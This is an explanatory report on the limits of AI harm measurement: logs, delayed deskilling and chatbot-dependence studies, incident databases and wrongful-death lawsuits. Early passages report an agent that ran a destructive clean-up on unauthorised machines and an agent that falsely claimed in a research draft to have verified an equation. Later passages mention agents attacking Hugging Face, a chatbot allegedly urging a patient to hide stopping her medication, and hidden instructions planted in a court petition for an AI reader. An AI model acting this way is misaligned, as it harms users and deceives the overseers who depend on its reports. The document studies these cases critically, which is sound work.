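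But records help only if someone searches them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face first reached the public internet on July 8, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until eleven days later, on July 19, even though it had recorded the agents' actions.

A log may also record an action without recording the harm it caused. The GPT-5.6 system card describes an OpenAI employee who authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them may have been lost. The log has every command but not the size of the loss, which depends on whether a colleague had been working on that machine. OpenAI could ask because the user was on its own staff, but with an outside customer it would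 have to wait for a complaint. OpenAI cautions that its internal results are not a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

The argument is weakest when the agent's work is a document that other people will rely on. In another internal case, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had been given the known answer. The user challenged the claim and the agent found the fault. If a customer had accepted the draft, the log would have shown a small edit to a text file, and the damage would have come later, when an engineer at another company used the equation.

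## Studies of delayed and latent harm

The equation in that research draft might sit in a file for two years before an engineer relied on it. Until then, even a perfect reporting system would receive no reports, because nobody would have been hurt. Such delay takes three forms. Some harm builds up with exposure, as when people come to depend on a chatbot or lose a skill they have stopped practising. Some defects, such as faulty code or a wrong entry in a record, do no harm until something triggers them. Other harm happens at once but people recognise it late, as when a doctor misses a tumour or a biased system turns down a good tenant.

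### Why fast growth hides slow harm

If cumulative use of a system doubles every D months and a harm takes L months to appear, only a fraction 2^(−L/D) of all use to date is old enough for the harm to have appeared. For example, if cumulative use doubles every year and the harm takes three years to appear, the fraction is one eighth.

| Time for use to double | Harm shows after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
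|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 71% | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 2 years | 84% | 71% | 35% | 18% |

When harm is delayed, the rule of three applies only to uses old enough for the harm to have appeared. If only 125,000 of a million uses are that old, the upper bound rises from 3 incidents per million uses to 24. If only one incident in twenty becomes known even after the delay, the bound rises to 480.

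When use has grown quickly, a company's latest total includes many uses too recent to have shown a delayed harm. If only one eighth of eight billion uses are old enough, that still leaves a billion, and someone should have noticed a harm that was common and easy to recognise. A product may also be too new for anyone to have developed a harm that needs years of exposure. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so in October 2026 even its first users had used it for less than four years, and a harm that takes five years of use to develop could not have appeared in anyone.

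Early cases can also make the delay look shorter than it is. Suppose AI use doubles every year, and half of all cases take six months to show while the other half take five years. About 96% of the cases known today would be six-month cases. An investigator who estimated the delay from them would conclude that nearly all the harm had already surfaced, when 63% of it was still to come.

Developers often replace a model before anyone could trace delayed harm to it. If a harm takes three years to show and a new model comes out every six months, the model responsible will be six versions old. The developer can say, often truthfully, that its current model is different. Most of the old model's API logs will have been deleted long before then.

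### Doctors who stop practising

The best evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, partly because doctors there already track their adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

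*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI after the tool was introduced with ones from the three months before. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648. A count of incidents would include none of those 39 people, because each went home with a reassuring result and an adenoma can take years to become cancer, if it ever does.

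Loss of skill is only one explanation for the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with or without AI, against 795 in the first. Patients examined without AI were also slightly younger in the second period, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The association remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences the centres didn't record. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

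If the loss of skill is real, it could also make AI look better than it is. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the tool and 22.4% without it, so a trial that began after the tool arrived would show a gain of about 3 points. But the rate with the tool was about 3 points lower than the 28.4% doctors had achieved before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials of such tools may have overstated the benefit for this reason. The same numbers would arise if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

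In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI caused a lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

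| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. This null result is more informative than an absence of patient complaints, which could have occurred even if the doctors had become much worse.

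The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish finding. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their attention may have slipped only for as long as they had the tool. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from AI, and if they largely ignored it, they had no reason to lose a skill. A measure that leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres would also miss a decline in spotting them. The statistical ranges overlap too. Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, while the Polish odds were between 11% and 47% lower. The Norwegian result makes a lasting loss as large as the central Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. Some of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, too few to tell much about them individually.

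Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, cites work by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring because unaided detection did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve naturally over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

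Outside medicine, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but afterwards they did worse without it and gave up more often. Random assignment makes AI help the likely cause, a conclusion the Polish comparison can't support. But the trials measured performance soon after a task, and it would take repeated tests of the same people to show whether such drops lead to a loss of skill over years.

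### Chatbots, loneliness and attachment

Dependence on chatbots is harder to study than polyp detection because people who are already lonely may seek out chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

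People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the month, after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, from about 1 to 28 minutes a day on average, so the trial doesn't show that longer use caused these differences. It can show only the effects of conversation style and subject, which were assigned at random. For example, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot.

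Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial doesn't establish general claims about chatbots, whether a company cites the fall in loneliness as reassurance or a critic cites the results for heavy users.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford randomised a chatbot's warmth in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They altered the internal calculations of an open model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that actively sought a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single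 conversation and returned a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the same sessions, people became sadder when conversations ended, and faster with the warm versions. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a signal of dependence, though it is a statistical category and not a diagnosis.

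People who had used a warm version for four weeks were also more interested in future AI companionship. A single conversation had no clear effect on this interest a month later. A developer that tested its model with one conversation per person, or asked people which of two replies they preferred, would detect the initial appeal but not the later attachment.

Despite the attachment, warmth had no discernible effect on mental or social health. The estimated difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold versions was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). This rules out all but a tiny average effect over four weeks, but not harm to a few vulnerable people or harm that takes a year to appear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports another null result, from a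 21-day randomised trial of 183 people. Those who chatted daily with an AI companion were no lonelier overall than those who played word games, and at a follow-up four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

In longer studies of chatbots so far, people have chosen for themselves how much to use them. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. They surveyed people in four countries four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased use of chatbots for companionship predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis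 exploratory. Repeated surveys let them see which change came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could still have caused both.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive users tended to remain so, and those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with others and had lower well-being. Engagement one standard deviation higher went with about 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. The indirect links to well-being, through continued use or less time with others, were much smaller, at about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and early use had no direct link to later well-being. Zhang and colleagues measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced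 friends or filled an existing gap.

Zhang and colleagues' study also shows how a year's delay limits what researchers can learn. About 63% of participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and the most intensive users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but this can't show what happened to the people who left. The researchers also had no access to Character.AI's records of changes to its models, so they couldn't tell whether participants had been talking to the same system all year.

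Small average effects matter because so many people use chatbots. Suppose a chatbot lowered every user's well-being by 0.03 standard deviations, and 10% of users were below a level that marks serious trouble. The share would rise to about 10.5%, which is another half a million people among 100 million users. None of them could know that the chatbot was the reason, so nobody would have an incident to report. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress can't show whether this is happening, because they don't compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

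### Code that fails later

Suppose a coding assistant writes payroll software for 500 companies in 2026, and the software handles leap years wrongly. It pays everyone correctly until February 29, 2028, when it fails at all 500 companies. If another thousand companies had used the same code without trouble until then, their records would not have helped reveal the fault. Yet anyone could have found the fault in 2026 by setting a test computer's clock forward to that date.

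Security flaws need an attacker to trigger them, and researchers can look for them before that happens. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 programming tasks. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote had security flaws. The researchers chose tasks that invite well-known mistakes, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary programming, and coding models have changed a lot since 2021. They also didn't compare Copilot with human programmers. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write the same program with or without an AI assistant. Students with the assistant introduced critical security flaws at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without it.

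Both studies counted flaws that had harmed nobody, which an incident count would miss. They can't show how many of those flaws attackers would later find, or how soon. Flaws written by people can stay hidden for years, even in heavily used software. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was in released versions from March 2012, but the public didn't learn of it until April 2014. During those two years, attackers could have used it to steal passwords without leaving a trace in ordinary server logs.

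Measuring the same interval for AI-written code is difficult, because a project's history records when someone added each line but often not whether a model wrote it. Growth in the amount of code also makes the known flaws a poor guide to the total. If people find half of the remaining flaws every two years and the total amount of AI-written code doubles every year, only about a third of the flaws written so far will be known at any time. If the code doubles every six months, the share is a fifth, even though people find flaws just as quickly.

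A wrong record may also do no harm until someone uses it. If an AI agent enters a patient's blood group incorrectly, the error has no effect until the patient needs a transfusion. Hospitals normally test the blood again before a transfusion, which can catch the error because the test doesn't rely on the record. A hospital could estimate the number of wrong entries now by comparing a random sample with the original laboratory results.

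### Wrong decisions that look normal

When a person misses an adenoma or a program rejects a good tenant, the harm has begun, but the result looks like thousands of correct ones. A second opinion can reveal mistaken diagnoses before the patients become ill. If specialists at a hospital re-examined 1,000 scans that an AI system had passed as clear and found tumours in five, the hospital could estimate how often cleared scans contain tumours and call those five patients back. Specialists also miss tumours, so the true number might be higher.

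A second opinion is less useful for detecting bias, because each refusal may have a plausible reason. An auditor could send a letting company 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity. If the company accepted 30% of one group and 25% of the other, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The second group would have received 50 extra refusals, but nobody could identify which ones they were. Each applicant sees only one decision, so a database of individual complaints might contain none of them.

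### How a claim of hidden harm can be checked

Anyone can claim that a technology causes delayed harm that no one has yet observed. They could predict damage within ten years and, if none appeared, extend the prediction to twenty. If every record without observed harm is considered too short, no evidence could ever count in a system's favour. The same argument would apply equally to chatbots and bicycles, so it would give regulators no reason to worry more about chatbots.

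The objection is right about claims made without saying when the harm should appear. But a record too short to reveal a harm isn't evidence that the harm exists, so people still need some other reason to take the possibility seriously. Drugs with delayed effects are a general reason for caution, but not a reason to believe any particular claim about AI.

A claim of delayed harm can be checked if whoever makes it specifies a mechanism, a latency and a test. Budzyń and colleagues proposed that doctors who rely on AI pay less attention without it, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with the tool. The latency was at most about three months, and the test was the detection rate without AI, which fell but could have stayed the same or risen. Pedersen and colleagues then tested whether a loss persists after doctors stop using AI, and did not find one. Anyone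 who still claims a lasting loss would now need to say how small it is or which doctors it affects.

In a useful test, researchers also state in advance what size of effect would matter. By the usual statistical standards, they need roughly 1,250 examinations in each period to find a fall in detection from 30% to 25%, and more than 30,000 to find a fall from 30% to 29%. A small study that finds no effect may be as uninformative as a log that nobody read.

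Some claims will take years to resolve, even when they are stated properly. A lower adenoma detection rate matters because missed adenomas can become cancers, but *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* notes that large studies have yet to show whether AI's effect on detection changes how many people get bowel cancer or die of it. Until they do, the detection rate is an early substitute for those outcomes. A hospital can still act on it, for example by having doctors do some colonoscopies without AI and checking whether their results decline.

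## Press coverage and the incident databases built on it

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from news stories. Two public databases collect these stories, the AI Incident Database, which is compiled by people, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is compiled by software. They are good evidence that AI systems have caused harm but poor evidence of how much, because an event normally has to interest a newsroom before it can reach either database. A mother who loses money to a clone of her daughter's voice has a story to tell a journalist, but a patient who goes home with a missed adenoma doesn't know that anything went wrong.

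### From an article to an entry

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a man on lithium fell ill after a chatbot recommended ibuprofen. Before the story can enter the AI Incident Database, somebody has to read it and submit it through a web form. An editor then decides whether there is a plausible argument that an AI system did harm or nearly did. If the database already has an entry for the event, the editor adds the article to it, and otherwise opens a new one. If the man sued a year later, an editor could add coverage of the lawsuit to the same entry. In March 2025, each entry contained between 1 and 58 reports (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*).

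Sean McGregor began work on the database in late 2018, hoping to do for AI what shared accident records had done for aviation. He expected companies and governments to contribute incidents too, but he writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that this has not happened as he hoped. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of them submit what they happen to read, though some also set up alerts or search by keyword.

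The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a very different process. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's software takes the groups tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether to merge them.

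The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. The man's lawsuit would therefore probably count as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained. For 2024, the same process reduced eight entries to one case.

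On November 12, 2026, the OECD's monitor held about 19,011 entries, having grown by roughly 24 a day since mid-September. Of 17 entries from that date, eight were classed as hazards, including a Munich company's $30 million funding round for military drone software and a central banker's warning about jobs. Two of the eight concerned alleged cheating with smart glasses in the same South Korean accountancy exam.

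The AI Incident Database is much smaller, with entry numbers reaching 1618 by the end of July 2026. New entries rose from about 30 a month in June and July 2025 to 36 a month between February and April 2026 and 49 a month between May and July.

### What makes an event news

Richards and colleagues point out that the press favours surprising or controversial events, and what counts as surprising changes over time. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student project, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped the database's articles by subject and found that robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply as journalists turned to subjects such as predictive policing, and after the release of ChatGPT they wrote much more about chatbots and deepfakes. The fall in coverage doesn't mean that robots had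 stopped hurting people. Similarly, the national news might report the first lithium poisoning linked to a chatbot but probably not the fiftieth.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes. It finds that some themes' share of coverage grew, some themes' share shrank, and other themes came and went. A theme's share can shrink even when the number of stories about it rises. If stories about privacy rose from 100 to 120 a year while the total doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, their share would fall from 10% to 6%.

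Journalists also need somebody to write about. A scam victim can say how much she lost, but nobody can identify the 50 applicants whom a biased letting company wrongly refused. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk, has never shown more than three incidents a year in its category for socioeconomic and environmental harm. As a measure of harm, that is implausibly low for a technology that employers use to score job applicants and landlords use to set rents. By contrast, MIT classified 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 as malicious use, compared with 35% across all years. Most of those were frauds, scams and similar manipulation.

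Incidents involving famous companies are also more newsworthy. Richards and colleagues found that one of 16 large technology companies, such as Google, Meta and Tesla, was the developer or deployer (the organisation that put the system to use) in 35% of 962 incidents. At least 41 of the incidents were crashes of Tesla cars. These companies have an enormous number of users, so they may well be involved in a large share of all incidents, including unreported ones.

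But fame also affects which companies an article names. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told him that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the press mentions Meta but not the tool that made the fake. The maker of that tool could truthfully say it knew of no press report linking its product to fraud.

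Language also limits coverage, because nearly all the database's articles are in English. Atherton has been trying to correct this. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Its share is presumably this high because an editor searched its newspapers, not because a tenth of the world's AI incidents happened there. Similar searches in other countries would probably turn up many more cases. An earlier roundup by Atherton also includes previously missed incidents, especially from media in languages other than English.

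Even a newsworthy event may go unreported if nobody will talk about it. Companies worry about liability, and McGregor explains that people who sue them could obtain any written record of harm. Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports that editors had marked as responses and found only five in which a company had come forward on its own.

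Fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school received some of the heaviest coverage in the database. The parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and pressed the school to act. If they had decided that publicity would only make things worse for their daughters, the images might have left no public record.

### How late the entries arrive

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* includes a chart of reporting lag (the time between an incident and the first article about it) and a media landscape that shows how many reports come from each publication. Both describe only the cases that reached the database, so the chart probably understates the typical lag. A publication may look important in the media landscape because one active contributor reads it. One of the most prolific contributors told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles on an incident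 when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

An incident can take years to reach the database, even if the press covers it sooner. Of 119 dated entries from the May to July batch, 47 (about 40%) describe events from before 2026. One is the wrongful arrest of a woman in Maryland in 2021 after a facial recognition search. Another is a patient's stroke during sinus surgery in 2023, which an AI-enabled navigation system allegedly helped cause.

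In a third case, Google's phone alerts failed to give millions of people an urgent warning of a huge earthquake in Turkey in February 2023. The failure took more than three years to appear in the database, although the earthquake itself was widely known at once.

Late entries make the recent past look safer than it was. Suppose an earlier quarter had 150 incidents, all now in the database, and the latest quarter had 200, of which only 60% have been entered so far. The database would show a fall from 150 to 120, although incidents had risen by a third. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the figures for past years keep changing for this reason.

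### Why a count is not a rate

Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Atherton told him that closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise. The choice of starting year may explain another part, because Chen and colleagues found that a data collection problem reduced the number of reports the database took in during 2022. Unless editors have since filled that gap, growth measured from 2022, such as an eightfold rise in reports of malicious use, is partly an artefact of the low starting count.

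The databases also change how they identify and classify incidents. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models, and it is still relabelling earlier entries to match. McGregor says that his own team constantly refines its criteria for including incidents. A rise or fall in recorded incidents that coincides with such a change may have little to do with AI systems.

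Neither database has a denominator, though the OECD compares incidents with total AI news. On its monitor's front page, the OECD says incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In a conference presentation, the OECD (2026) describes the share as stable, perhaps because the presentation covers a different period.

An advantage of dividing incident stories by all AI news is that the share would not change if newspapers doubled their coverage of everything to do with AI. However, the amount of AI news depends on product launches, share prices and politics as well as on how much people use AI. The invented figures below show how much the share can differ from the risk.

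| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Harms | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harms per million uses | 1 | 2 |
| Harms that become news | 10 (1%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| All AI news events | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Incidents as a share of AI news | 1% | 0.5% |

In this example, AI becomes twice as dangerous per use, but its share of bad news halves. With other numbers, the share could rise while AI became safer. The OECD's falling share describes newspaper coverage, so it would not support a developer's claim that AI is safe.

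### Ordinary harms and vivid ones

The filters leave out most harms that are common and minor. They also combine very large numbers of harms into single entries. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. At that rate, it would have produced as many images in 15 minutes as the AI Incident Database has entries, yet an editor could reasonably record the whole episode as one incident.

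The databases also overrepresent vivid cases, some of which have weak evidence behind them. The police who investigated the New Jersey case never recovered an image. The pictures may still have existed, since some pupils and staff had reportedly seen them in group chats, but the evidence for this heavily covered incident depends on what people remember seeing. In the latest batch, nearly all titles contain a word such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". In one case, the evidence that a driver-assistance system was on during a fatal Tesla crash in Texas is the driver's own reported statement.

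A few contributors' interests can add to the distortion. Seven of the incidents Richards and colleagues studied concern ShotSpotter, a system police use to locate gunfire, and the researchers suspect this partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

Critics of AI companies can therefore misuse the databases as easily as the companies can. The monitor's 77 matching entries for 2025 cover the same few tragedies repeatedly, so reading them as 77 people whom a chatbot had encouraged to harm themselves would be an overcount. Treating the three cases that remained as the full extent of the problem would be an undercount, and probably a much larger error.

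### What the databases are good for

Defenders of the databases claim only that the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record. That is strictly true only if someone has removed duplicates, test results and false allegations. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some overcounting gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms. Their argument is convincing for bad chatbot advice, which is common and rarely makes the news, but less so for a rare and shocking event that newspapers cover repeatedly for months.

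The databases are also good at revealing unexpected kinds of failure. In April 2026, an apparently AI-generated picture misled officials in Daejeon, South Korea, who were searching for an escaped wolf. Scammers in Florida used fake images of missing dogs to get the owners to pay for veterinary treatment. A petition to a Brazilian labour court contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system that would read it. People writing test cases for a developer's monitor would be unlikely to think of all three.

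One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of incident can happen, so it matters little here that the press chooses which cases to cover. A developer could plant conversations modeled on each case and check whether its monitor catches them.

To find out whether a harm is becoming more common, Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases only as a lower limit and use other sources to estimate the harm and the amount of use separately. An analyst first has to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The framework then classifies the harm by whether use is growing and whether harm per use is growing. For instance, a harm is "escalating" if both are growing and "mitigating" if use is growing while harm per use is falling.

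For chatbots and self-harm in the United States, the researchers combined OpenAI's figures for distressed users with estimates of how many people use chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
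| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

More conversations went wrong in 2025 than in 2024, but they made up a smaller share of all conversations, so the framework classifies this harm as mitigating. The database alone would have shown only a sixfold rise in entries.

The estimates in the table are rough, and the totals may be far too high. OpenAI measured how often its models gave undesired replies in conversations it described as challenging, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those percentages to all such conversations on every company's chatbot. The trend is more reliable if the error was similar in both years. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their figures, 59% of simulations were classified as "mitigating" and 10% as "escalating", and in 32% the data didn't support any classification.

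If the totals are even roughly right, the two entries for 2024 cover about one in a million harmful replies. They give a correct lower bound but almost no idea of the size of the problem.

The framework also bars analysts from giving an estimate when the plausible values for a harm differ by more than a factor of 100. The researchers could not classify deepfake scams or cyberattacks, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and most failures go unreported. Yet fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 329 of the incidents in MIT's tracker, more than three quarters of those it attributes to malicious actors. Hundreds of press reports can't establish whether scams are getting more or less common per attempt, so a lack of reports about some other harm doesn't show that it is rare.

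## Lawsuits, complaints and company filings

Lawsuits don't depend on journalists' interest, and a judge can order a developer to hand over records that no journalist could get. But suing is slow and expensive, so a developer that has never lost a case may still have harmed many people who had no realistic way to sue.

### What it takes to sue

Suppose the man who took ibuprofen with his lithium lives in the United States and wants to sue the chatbot's developer. He first has to remember that he got the idea from the chatbot. He then has to prove that its advice caused the poisoning, and the developer may reply that he ignored a warning on the ibuprofen packet. He also has to show damage, in his case two nights in hospital and a week off work.

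He will also need a lawyer. American injury lawyers often take about a third of the award and pay the costs of the case themselves. If experts and filings cost $300,000 and the chance of winning is 20%, a win must bring in at least $4.5 million for the lawyer to break even on average, but the man's claim might be worth only $50,000.

He may also have given up his right to go to court. Many consumer contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge and jury, usually out of public view. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included such a clause, which users could opt out of for a short period. Companies cannot always enforce these clauses. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft could not force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, though that case was about competition, not injuries.

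A person harmed by a user has usually not agreed to such terms but faces a different obstacle. A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

The claims most likely to get past these obstacles involve a death and a surviving chat log. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion covering eight early suits against OpenAI, five of which were over deaths. Non-fatal harm almost certainly makes up a far larger share of all harm than the three in eight suits here.

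A chatbot's possible role in a death can go unnoticed until someone finds the chat log. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose of seizure medication. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a known risk of the illness. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that ChatGPT had drawn up a 25-day plan for stopping the drug and urged her to hide it from her doctors. The claims are unproven. Even if they are true, the official cause of death was accurate, and nobody studying death records would have had reason to suspect a chatbot. OpenAI said it had since discontinued the model she used.

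### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had searched his devices after his death in April and found his conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawyers at Edelson PC write in the *First Amended Complaint*, which Ostrovsky (2025) dates to October, that without the search, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever".

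The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They say that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but that the systems never stopped a conversation. They also say that the last photograph Adam uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

The lawyers give these figures without explaining how they got them. They cite OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outsiders can use, so they may have run Adam's messages through it themselves. In that case, the figures would show what OpenAI's software could detect, not what it reported to anyone at the time.

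Either way, the complaint includes a classifier's scores on a real case with a known outcome, which developers' published statistics do not. The software apparently detected the danger in hundreds of messages but missed it completely in the last photograph. Similar logs from dozens of cases could show which signs it tends to miss. They couldn't be used to estimate its recall for users in general, because families are more likely to sue when the log looks bad.

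The complaint also cites a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, gave acceptable answers 100% of the time when asked single questions about self-harm instructions, and 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines' lawyers accuse the company of having concealed this.

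OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides rely on the same chat history. Even a complete record of what a chatbot wrote may not show whether the person would have lived without it.

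In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the case with about a dozen others to be handled together. By December the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much still depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a product, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in December as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

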